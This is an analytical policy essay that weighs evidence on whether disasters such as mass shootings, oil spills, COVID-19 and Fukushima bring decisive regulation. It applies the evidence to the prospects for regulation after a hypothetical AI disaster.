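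Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better policies in the second period. Anyone who studied a single country after a disaster would probably have found an improvement and might have credited the disaster. But the correlation between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and types of hazard. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their long-term averages, and Japan's included losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement in the study, while Japan's did not change.

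The scores are a poor measure of decisive regulation. Governments graded themselves, and on their plans and institutions rather than on any power to stop a hazardous activity. Because the study divides by each country's average, a country with very few disaster deaths can also count as badly hit after a modest flood. The study is good evidence that worse disasters do not reliably bring better planning, but it doesn't rule out that a few exceptional ones do.

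Many of the same researchers then looked at cities, where officials are closer to the people affected. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, ranging from flood defences to evacuation plans. Nearly half of the measures addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. The disasters may not have prompted these measures, because cities in flood-prone places have reason to build flood defences whether or not a flood has just happened.

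Once the researchers allowed for city size and national politics, the number and severity of disasters had little effect overall. Deaths made almost no difference. Economic losses led cities to do more about the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and merit-based government. Cities with more frequent disasters tended to take fewer measures against other kinds of hazard. Recent disasters mattered more than older ones, which fits the idea that policy windows close.

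### Mass shootings and gun law

Research on American mass shootings addresses the question of new law more directly, because it counts bills and statutes. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They compared changes in legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. For example, if bills rose by five in a state with a shooting and by three in other states, they would attribute two bills to the shooting.

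A mass shooting led to about 15% more firearm bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths, but by one rough estimate, a single death in a mass shooting leads to as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Television may explain part of the difference, since an extra hour of gun-related evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. These results support Birkland's view that concentrated harm draws more attention than the same harm spread out.

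The effect on enacted laws was quite different, and depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not statistically significant |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun control | +115% | A fall, not statistically significant |
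| Laws that tighten gun control | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Many Republican legislators believed that armed citizens could stop an attacker, so they treated a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools the year after the 2018 murders at a high school in Parkland. Legislators who think the best protection against hostile AI is more capable AI could similarly respond to an AI disaster by paying companies to build more capable systems faster.

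The finding on stricter laws is less certain than the finding on bills. The people hired to classify the laws disagreed about almost half of them, which left only 37% for the analysis of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control. The method also misses any effect a shooting had on the whole country at once. After shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures under both parties passed significantly more laws tightening gun control. That result rests on only 11 cases, each a single state in a single year, but it is the one most favourable to the countercase. Studies dominated by smaller events may miss what happens after the worst ones.

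Disasters seem unlikely to change how individual politicians vote. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) scored 1,864 legislators in six states from −1 to 1 according to how strongly their votes favoured gun control. They then checked whether legislators changed their votes after any of 28 shootings in their districts between 2011 and 2022. On average they did not. In California, the most detailed part of the study, the average score moved by −0.023, which is about 1% of the scale and easily explained by chance.

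The average combines large changes in opposite directions. Support for gun control rose significantly after eight of the shootings and fell significantly after nine. But each of these estimates depends on one or two legislators, so one person's change of mind could account for the whole effect. The study also compared legislators with colleagues in the same state, so a shooting that changed support equally across a legislature would appear to have no effect.

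Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had represented districts where shootings took place. Most described their own behaviour differently, saying they had responded with new bills or votes. One Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost it a million dollars in the next election. The researchers could not confirm the warning, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about firearms policy for 181 days. Chen and Kappelman think party polarisation explains most of their result. A legislator who already votes for every gun control bill cannot become more supportive after a shooting, and one who opposes them all may fear the party more than the voters.

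### Why Congress can pass laws while members' support falls

Matthew Kahn found that disasters made representatives less likely to support the related bills, which seems to contradict the history of American environmental law. His paper *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* compared fifteen House votes that followed five disasters with hundreds of other environmental votes between 1973 and 2002. The average representative was 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on those fifteen votes than on other environmental votes in the same year.

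The environmental side nevertheless won eight of the fifteen:

| Disaster | Votes | Won by the environmental side | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal toxic waste dump, New York, 1978 | 3 | 3 | A $1.6 billion fund to clean up toxic waste passed, 274 to 94 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | 1 | A halt to new construction permits failed, 135 to 254 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | 1 | 1 | Public reporting of toxic emissions passed, 212 to 211 |
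| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3 | 0 | Full compensation by reactor owners failed, 119 to 300 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 4 | 3 | A limit on states' own liability rules failed, 171 to 252 |

Kahn's explanation is that the bills changed more than the representatives did. After a disaster, committed environmentalists see an opportunity and propose tougher measures. Sponsors of the measures that followed these disasters had voted for the environmental side about 73% of the time overall, compared with 57% for sponsors of other environmental measures. A moderate might support an ordinary safety bill in any year and still reject a much stricter one after a disaster. Their recorded support for environmental protection would then fall, even if their views had stayed the same or become somewhat greener.

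The choice of votes also matters, because Kahn relied on the League of Conservation Voters to identify important votes, and the League usually leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the House narrowly accepted an amendment that removed the limit on liability when a spill resulted from ordinary negligence. The next day it rejected a similar amendment by 185 votes to 197. The fifteen votes include both of these but not the one later on the second day, when the House passed the whole bill by 375 to 5.

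Congress had been unable to agree on a national oil spill liability law since 1975, and it enacted one in 1990. The disaster could have broken that deadlock even if Kahn's result is right, because he compared votes on different subjects within the same year. That comparison cannot show whether a bill would have reached the floor without the disaster. In a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, he stressed that the disasters had not reduced regulation.

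According to the same release, regulation grew more after Love Canal than in the other four cases, partly because the United States had so many waste sites for officials to rank and clean up. Kahn thought regulation was least likely to grow where there were few polluters to control, or where fines and public disapproval could persuade companies to change. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, so by his reasoning an AI disaster might not produce a large new bureaucracy. But a government may not need one to stop a few companies. For example, the NRC paused reactor licensing in 1979 with its existing staff and powers.

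### How far the findings apply to technological accidents

Natural hazards are a weak comparison for AI because nobody makes them. After a flood, a government can build defences or restrict where people live, but it has no company to investigate and no product to ban. Floods are also familiar, so officials may learn little from another one. If blame moves governments to act, as the LessWrong writer lc argued, policy should change more after industrial accidents than after natural disasters.

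Mass shootings do have culprits, and the proposed laws would restrict a product. But Americans had argued about guns for decades before most of these shootings, and well-organised groups had already taken sides. If AI regulation became as partisan as gun control, a disaster might strengthen both parties' existing positions. More politicians would be free to change their minds if the disaster came before most of them had taken a position.

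The average effect could also be near zero if most disasters changed nothing and a few changed a great deal, as the friction model predicts. A regression that estimates the typical effect of a slightly worse disaster could easily miss those few. Advocates of the countercase can fairly point this out, but they would still have to explain why an AI disaster would be one of the exceptions.

The few statistical studies of technological accidents mostly concern nuclear power, and they find larger effects. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei 2014) examined how much reactor capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, although the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but none worldwide. Construction starts depend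 on costs and demand as well as policy. American companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident, so the American result may partly reflect a decline that had already begun.

*Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* (2020) comes closer to counting government decisions. It covers 34 developed countries from 1980 to 2015 and finds that they had more renewable energy policies in force after nuclear accidents. The effect faded after about seven years. After the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan and after Fukushima, the researchers found increases both in policies that funded research and in policies that helped spread existing technology. They found neither increase after Chernobyl.

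These figures are weaker evidence for the countercase than they first appear. A subsidy for solar panels makes a country less dependent on reactors without making any reactor safer, and the count weights minor and major programmes equally. There were also only three accidents, and each reached every country at the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that encouraged renewable energy in those years, such as cheaper equipment or concern about the climate.

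*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear incidents, found that incidents became significantly less frequent after Chernobyl and that moderately damaging ones became rarer after Three Mile Island. Extreme losses remained possible after both changes, and they are the kind of risk that matters most in arguments about catastrophic AI. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from regulation, because operators also had their own reasons to avoid accidents.

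Research on other industries often addresses a different question. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, for example, uses data from 127 countries to test whether business-friendly policies make disasters more likely, rather than which policies follow them. A direct test of the countercase would list every serious technological accident in several countries, record whether a binding safety rule followed within a fixed time, and compare the results with similar industries that had no accident. None of these studies does that, so the share of technological disasters that lead to decisive regulation is still unknown.

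Researchers would first have to agree on what belongs on such a list for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows that the main databases use different definitions. The AI Incident Database includes events in which AI caused harm or nearly did, while the AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could cause harm. Recent laws tend to use narrower categories. News coverage may distort the record further, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends tools to flag cases that went viral but did little damage.

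Some researchers have begun to connect incidents with existing laws. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines whether the harm in individual incidents triggered duties under rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Measuring how often new laws follow incidents would require agreement on which incidents to count. If three laws followed 30 serious incidents, the rate would be 10%, but including another 2,970 near misses and minor complaints would reduce it to 0.1%.

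## Why did some highly visible disasters bring no decisive regulation?

COVID-19, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the East Palestine train derailment and the Equifax data breach all drew heavy American news coverage and led to congressional hearings. Congress did not pass a major law to prevent a repeat of any of them. Federal agencies did more, using powers they already had. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for several months, which counts as decisive regulation.

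### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other infectious agent in ways that can make it deadlier or easier to spread. They do this to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. Some biosecurity experts thought the research too risky before 2020. The possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident gave governments an obvious reason to restrict it.

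The United States had little law to build on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. One programme controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents, but other federal policy has mostly applied to research the government funds.

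Congress acted quickly on the pandemic itself. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws it enacted between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for tests, loans, sick leave and unemployment benefits, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. A spending law for 2023 included a section on risky research, which the White House has since cited as authority for its own policies.

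Those policies first changed substantially in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the new rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 was first identified. The rules required special reviews for more experiments, but were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order that told officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the 2024 rules within 120 days. Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work.

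The White House missed the early September deadline for the replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could do serious harm to society. Examples include making a virus spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must first review research that only might have such a result. Scientists who find that their work has come under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and up to five years of future funding.

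NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The policy binds anyone who depends on federal grants. But a laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new statute. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, along with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers, but the 2026 policy leaves the question to a working group.

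The policy also had not fully taken effect by late November 2026. Agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance within 120 days, but Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy among future changes. Meanwhile, the NIH kept a hold on the projects it had already flagged.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the vague wording in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

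A statute would be harder for a later president to undo, but Congress has not passed one. The leading bill is the Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky. It would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research, but would leave out most privately funded research. A Senate committee approved it by 8 votes to 1 in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The committee approved it again in July 2025, by 11 votes to 2, and both opponents were Democrats (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). Paul reported the bill to the full Senate that September (U.S. Senate, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025), but AIP's tracker records no floor vote (*Risky Research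 Review Act of 2025*).

### Was COVID-19 a warning shot that failed?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a remote chance that risky research caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, should have been enough to ban the most dangerous research of this kind. They thought a ban would have done little harm, because few scientists do this work and it has brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 they found that such research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and they thought the issue had become so politicised that a ban might be further away than before the pandemic.

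Events since then have weakened part of their argument. The United States now refuses to fund the research they had in mind, and both the 2024 rules and the 2025 order cite the pandemic or respond to it. But their complaint was about the whole world, and a US funding decision does not stop laboratories in other countries.

Some who expect a disaster to bring regulation reply that COVID-19 was the wrong kind of disaster. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc argued that Congress did not restrict American gain-of-function laboratories because COVID-19 had not come from one, and the public did not see that such laboratories might cause the next pandemic. A commenter objected that the virus might well have come from a laboratory, but that activists could not use the story because it was too complicated and had no single point of failure.

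The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. A group of 27 experts advising the World Health Organization concluded after more than three years that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals. But WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses had to stay open, and WHO appealed to China for more data. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory leak more likely, though with low confidence. Senator Tom Cotton responded that the priority was to "make China pay", Fortune (2025) reported. Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, and Paul were still arguing about the origin at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

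Government action did not require scientific agreement. The Trump administration believed in the laboratory leak and restricted the research while scientists still disagreed. But the dispute made the pandemic's origin a partisan question, so policy depended on who was in office. It also gave politicians a foreign government to blame, and punishing China would not make American laboratories safer.

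An AI disaster could be just as hard to attribute. Another of lc's commenters imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In this scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI was responsible, but nobody knows which one, and the explosion is no longer news. A countercase that excludes disasters with disputed causes would have to exclude this one too.

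DeLeo, Birkland and their co-authors offer a different defence. They found that the pandemic did not meet several parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and revealed the possibility of further harm, but it was not sudden in the way that an earthquake or plane crash is. It was not concentrated in one place, and American health officials knew about the virus at least a week before most of the public. Even so, in their data, which cover 1995 to 2020, COVID-19 had a far larger effect on *New York Times* coverage than SARS, Ebola or earlier influenza outbreaks. That attention did not lead to preventive law, at least in the months they studied.

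Other scholars do count the pandemic as a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example, and suggests that the flood of information and misinformation made people pay less attention to later disasters. It compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the last two groups. The hurricanes may have differed in other ways, so the pandemic is only one possible explanation.

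A poor fit with Birkland's definition cannot fully explain why no law followed, because thalidomide also fit it poorly and still led to a law, with the help of a bill that was already under way. The definition also supports the countercase less than it seems to, because an AI disaster might unfold over months, cross borders and become known to a company's staff first. It would then resemble the pandemic more than a plane crash.

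### Deepwater Horizon and Exxon Valdez

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil escaped from the well for 87 days. A federal court estimated that more than 3 million barrels reached the Gulf, over ten times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989.

Regulators acted within weeks. In May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order in June. Salazar issued a revised one in July and lifted it in October. He also broke up the agency that had both collected the government's oil revenue and regulated the industry's safety. The Interior Department issued new rules on well design and safety management that autumn, and a broader rule on well control in 2016. It loosened parts of the 2016 rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

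Congress did much less. In July 2010 the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have written stricter drilling standards into law and removed a $75 million limit on companies' liability for damage from offshore spills. The Senate never voted on it. A presidential commission called for legislation the following January, but by then Republicans had taken control of the House. The main law that passed, in 2012, sent most of the civil fines from the spill to the Gulf states to help them recover.

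After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with no votes against the final version. The Act phased in double hulls for tankers, raised the limits on what polluters had to pay, and strengthened a fund for cleaning up spills. DeLeo and colleagues note that the disaster broke the long deadlock over oil spill liability. One sticking point had been whether a national law should override stricter state laws, and Congress let the states keep them.

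The long argument had left Congress with a detailed bill, which it lacked in 2010. Who would bear the cost also mattered. Tanker owners had until 2015 to replace their last single-hulled ships, whereas the halt to drilling immediately threatened jobs on the coast that the oil had polluted. Politicians in Louisiana demanded during the clean-up that drilling resume.

The 1990 Act may have made a new law seem less urgent because it already made BP responsible for the clean-up. In June 2010 BP also agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. Salazar could stop drilling and rewrite the rules without Congress, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped licensing reactors in 1979.

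### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Eleven of the 38 derailed cars carried hazardous materials. Three days later, officials had crews release and burn vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, because they feared the tank cars would explode. The fire sent a black cloud over the town. Nobody died, but residents had to leave their homes, and many worried long afterwards about their health and water.

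Within four weeks, Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act with colleagues from both parties. It would have set standards for the trackside sensors that detect hot bearings. Federal rules did not require these sensors at the time. The bill would also have required at least two crew members on most freight trains and raised the maximum fines for safety violations.

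The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2023 by 16 votes to 11, but Vance and one other Republican were the only members of their party to vote for it. Railway companies objected to the crew requirement in particular, saying there was no evidence that it would improve safety. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and it never got a floor vote. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

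Some of the bill's aims advanced in other ways. Soon after the derailment, the large railways promised to install about 1,000 more sensors. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two-person crews on most trains, but it had proposed that rule in 2022, before the derailment, so the disaster at most helped it along. The National Transportation Safety Board, which found that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary, did not publish its findings until June 2024, when the best chance of passing the bill had probably gone.

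### The Equifax breach

Equifax, one of the three main American credit-reporting companies, announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data. They had taken information on about 147 million people, including many Social Security numbers. The hackers got in through a web software flaw that had had a fix available since March. Most of the victims had never chosen to give Equifax their data.

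Seven weeks later, the Senate voted 51 to 50, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie, to cancel a new rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block group lawsuits by customers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner then proposed automatic fines for credit-reporting companies, starting at $100 for each person whose data they lost. Their bill never received a vote. In May 2018 Congress did make it free for people to freeze their credit files, as part of a law that mainly relaxed banking rules.

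In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. But the full House never voted on it, largely because its supporters could not agree on whether it should override stronger state laws such as California's, or on when people should be able to sue. A successor bill failed in 2024 when the committee cancelled a planned vote.

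A similar question about state law had stalled oil spill legislation until 1989, when the *Exxon Valdez* disaster gave both sides a reason to settle. The Equifax breach provided no such reason. The theft of Social Security numbers produced no television images comparable to those of oil-covered birds. Victims of later fraud usually couldn't tell whether the Equifax hackers were to blame. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, which made it look more like espionage than a threat to people's bank accounts.

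### Which conditions recur

Six conditions might explain why these disasters did not lead to a major law. The *Exxon Valdez* spill did lead to one, so any condition that was also present there cannot be enough to prevent such a law.

| Condition | COVID-19 | Deepwater Horizon | East Palestine | Equifax | *Exxon Valdez* (law passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed cause | Yes | No | No | No | No |
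| Dispersed harm | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| No ready bill | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, as rival bills competed | No |
| Organised resistance | Some scientists | Oil companies | Railways | Business groups | Oil and shipping companies |
| Partisan division | Yes | Yes | Yes, despite sponsors from both parties | Partly | Little |
| Partial action | Relief laws, then funding rules | Drilling halt and new rules | Crew rule and industry promises | Free credit freezes and a settlement | Exxon's clean-up |

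A disputed cause helps explain the lack of decisive regulation only for COVID-19. In the cases of BP, Norfolk Southern and Equifax, the public had a large company to blame and investigators could say broadly what had gone wrong. This is a problem for lc's version of the countercase, which relies on the public's desire to punish an industry. People were furious with all three companies, but punishing one company can take the place of regulating its competitors. BP agreed to pay more than $20 billion to settle government claims, and other companies kept drilling in deep water. After an AI disaster, a government might ruin the developer responsible and let its rivals continue.

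Every case met organised resistance, including the one that produced a law, and Kefauver overcame the drug industry's opposition in 1962. Resistance seems to matter most when opponents need only a minority to block a bill, as the railways' allies did in the Senate. Partisan division made blocking easier there, but in the Equifax case a privacy bill with overwhelming support from both parties in committee still failed over its details.

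Having a bill ready doesn't guarantee regulation either. The Railway Safety Act was available almost at once but did not pass, while the Oil Pollution Act passed after 15 years of argument. The oil spill bill differed because Congress had already identified the main disagreements and could settle them when the pressure came. After mass shootings, there are plenty of gun bills but no agreement on them.

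Partial action is the only other condition found in all four failures, and it fits the friction model, in which small responses relieve the pressure for a large one. But governments and companies do something after almost every disaster, including some that lead to new laws. The FAA dealt with the immediate danger from the Boeing 737 MAX by grounding it, and Congress still changed the certification rules the following year. Partial action may also be a sign that a law was unlikely anyway, because officials use their existing powers when they expect Congress to do nothing.

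Four failures and one success are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, so none of them can reliably predict what governments will do. Except for COVID-19, the cases were also much smaller than the AI disaster that lc imagined. Nobody died in East Palestine or from the theft at Equifax, so a defender of the countercase can reasonably expect governments to react more strongly to an AI system that killed thousands of people. However, the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* also killed nobody, and it led to a stricter law than COVID-19 did, although the pandemic killed millions.

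## Why do countries respond differently to the same disaster?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people had to leave their homes. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people, but nobody died of radiation sickness. Every government learned of the accident at about the same time, yet Germany decided within months to close all its reactors, while Britain went on planning new ones. Comparing their responses helps separate the effect of a disaster from the effect of differences between countries.

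### What governments did after Fukushima

| Country | First response | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Suspended its oldest reactors within days, then passed a law to close them all by 2022 | Closed the last three in April 2023 |
| Japan | Kept reactors shut after inspections and created a new regulator | Restarted reactors from 2015 |
| Italy | Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011 | The government approved a draft law to allow new reactors in 2025 |
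| United States | The NRC issued three safety orders in March 2012 | Companies finished two new reactors in 2023 and 2024 |
| Britain | Reviewed safety and continued with plans for new reactors | Approved new plants in 2016 and 2025 |
| France | Ordered safety upgrades | Set a limit on nuclear power's share of electricity in 2015 and repealed it in 2023 |
| China | Stopped approving new reactors until October 2012 | Approved at least ten a year from 2022 to 2025 |

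Germany could move quickly because it was returning to an earlier policy. A 2002 law had banned new reactors and limited existing ones to an average life of about 32 years. In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by eight to 14 years. It changed course on 14 March 2011, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The government suspended the seven oldest reactors for three months, and an eighth that was already out of service stayed off. A law in August cancelled the extension, permanently closed those eight and set final shutdown dates for the other nine.

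German courts later found the moratorium unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court let stand a ruling that the state of Hesse had broken the law by closing the Biblis plant without consulting its owner, RWE (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). The lower court had also found that the environment ministry exceeded its discretion (Power Magazine). But the federal decision came only on 20 December 2013, more than two years after parliament had made the closures permanent. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. A government can apparently stop a hazardous activity on weak legal authority if its legislature soon provides a stronger legal basis.

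Germany has since kept to its decision, apart from running the last three reactors for an extra three and a half months during the energy crisis of 2022–23. In June 2026, former plant managers asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz to restart the most recently closed reactors, citing a report that up to 14 could be modernised. All of them are at some stage of decommissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power that November, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

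Japan's nuclear shutdown resulted less from a single decision than from reactors stopping for routine inspections and local opposition keeping them from restarting. By May 2012 none was running. In September 2012 the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, noted at the time that the Cabinet had not fully adopted the plan and that the opposition might soon take power. The opposition took power that December and dropped the target.

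Japan's new nuclear regulator lasted longer than the target. Before the accident, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also regulated its safety. In September 2012 Japan moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued stricter standards the next year. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another of its plants.

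Italy had closed its few reactors after a referendum that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. By 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new ones, but about 94% of those who voted that June rejected the idea. The decision was easy to carry out because Italy had no working reactors to replace.

After Fukushima, the American, British and French governments all tightened safety without giving up nuclear power. The NRC ordered plants to keep backup equipment for extreme events, improve the vents on some older reactors, and install better gauges in spent-fuel pools. A month before those orders, it had licensed two new reactors in Georgia over the objection of its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who wanted a binding commitment that the reactors would incorporate the lessons of Fukushima. In 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Britain approved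 Hinkley Point C in 2016 and Sizewell C in 2025. France announced plans for six new reactors in 2022.

China stopped approving new nuclear plants within a week of the Fukushima accident and began safety checks. The halt counts as decisive regulation, but it lasted only about 19 months, and work continued on reactors already under construction. When approvals resumed, the government at first allowed new plants only on the coast.

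### Types of response

*Decisive regulation* is only one of the things a government can do after a disaster. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, uses ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises to examine how industrialised democracies respond. The responses range from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to new institutions and tighter standards. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a presentation of the project before the book appeared, lists eight types. Fukushima provides examples of all of them:

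| Type of response | Example after Fukushima |
|---|---|
| Changing personnel | Japan replaced three senior energy officials |
| Gathering or disclosing more information | The European Union's stress tests of reactors |
| Delegating to private bodies | American power companies set up shared stores of emergency equipment |
| Tightening standards | The NRC's 2012 orders |
| Increasing liability or prosecution | Japan tried three former TEPCO executives, whom the courts acquitted |
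| Reorganising institutions | Japan's new regulator |
| Funding research | More public support for renewable energy research |
| Creating economic incentives | Japan's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity |

The list has no separate entry for ending an activity altogether, as Germany did. A ban could count as an extreme kind of tightening, but the difference matters for the strong claim that governments would halt dangerous AI. Of the eight types, only tighter standards are likely to stop anything directly, so a government could do the other seven after an AI disaster and leave the most dangerous systems running.

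*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) suggests that change is more likely to be significant rather than cosmetic if a government already wanted reforms that others had blocked, if the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, and if people think something similar could happen to them. It also helps if advocates tell a persuasive story and if several crises occur in succession. Germany fits most of this account, but its government had not wanted the reform it adopted and had legislated in the opposite direction three months earlier.

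### Opinion, parties and regulators

Germans had mostly turned against nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In a 2010 poll, 63% opposed extending the lives of the country's reactors and 25% supported it. Skea and colleagues argue that Fukushima changed general attitudes only slightly, and that a gradual change in what Germans thought they needed was more important. In 1991, 60% expected nuclear power to be a major energy source 30 years later, but by 2004 only 26% did. In Britain, by contrast, a poll taken a few months after Fukushima found 36% in favour of new reactors and 28% against.

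Germany also had a party that stood to gain from the disaster. The Greens grew largely out of the anti-nuclear movement and entered the national parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats also came out against nuclear power, and the two parties passed the 2002 law together. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, recalls that with several state elections imminent in March 2011, the governing parties feared heavy losses. Merkel's party also wanted to keep a coalition with the Greens possible. It still lost power in Baden-Württemberg in an election less than two weeks after the moratorium, when the Greens won enough votes to lead a state government for the first time.

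British voters had no comparable choice. The Liberal Democrats had opposed nuclear power in the 2010 election, but they joined a coalition that supported it and kept to the coalition agreement after Fukushima. British environmental groups were campaigning mainly against fossil fuels. Opponents of nuclear power in France had even less political support to draw on. EUROPP, a London School of Economics blog, describes anti-nuclear attitudes on the French left as shaky, partly because left-wing people who live near a plant are more supportive of nuclear power than those who don't.

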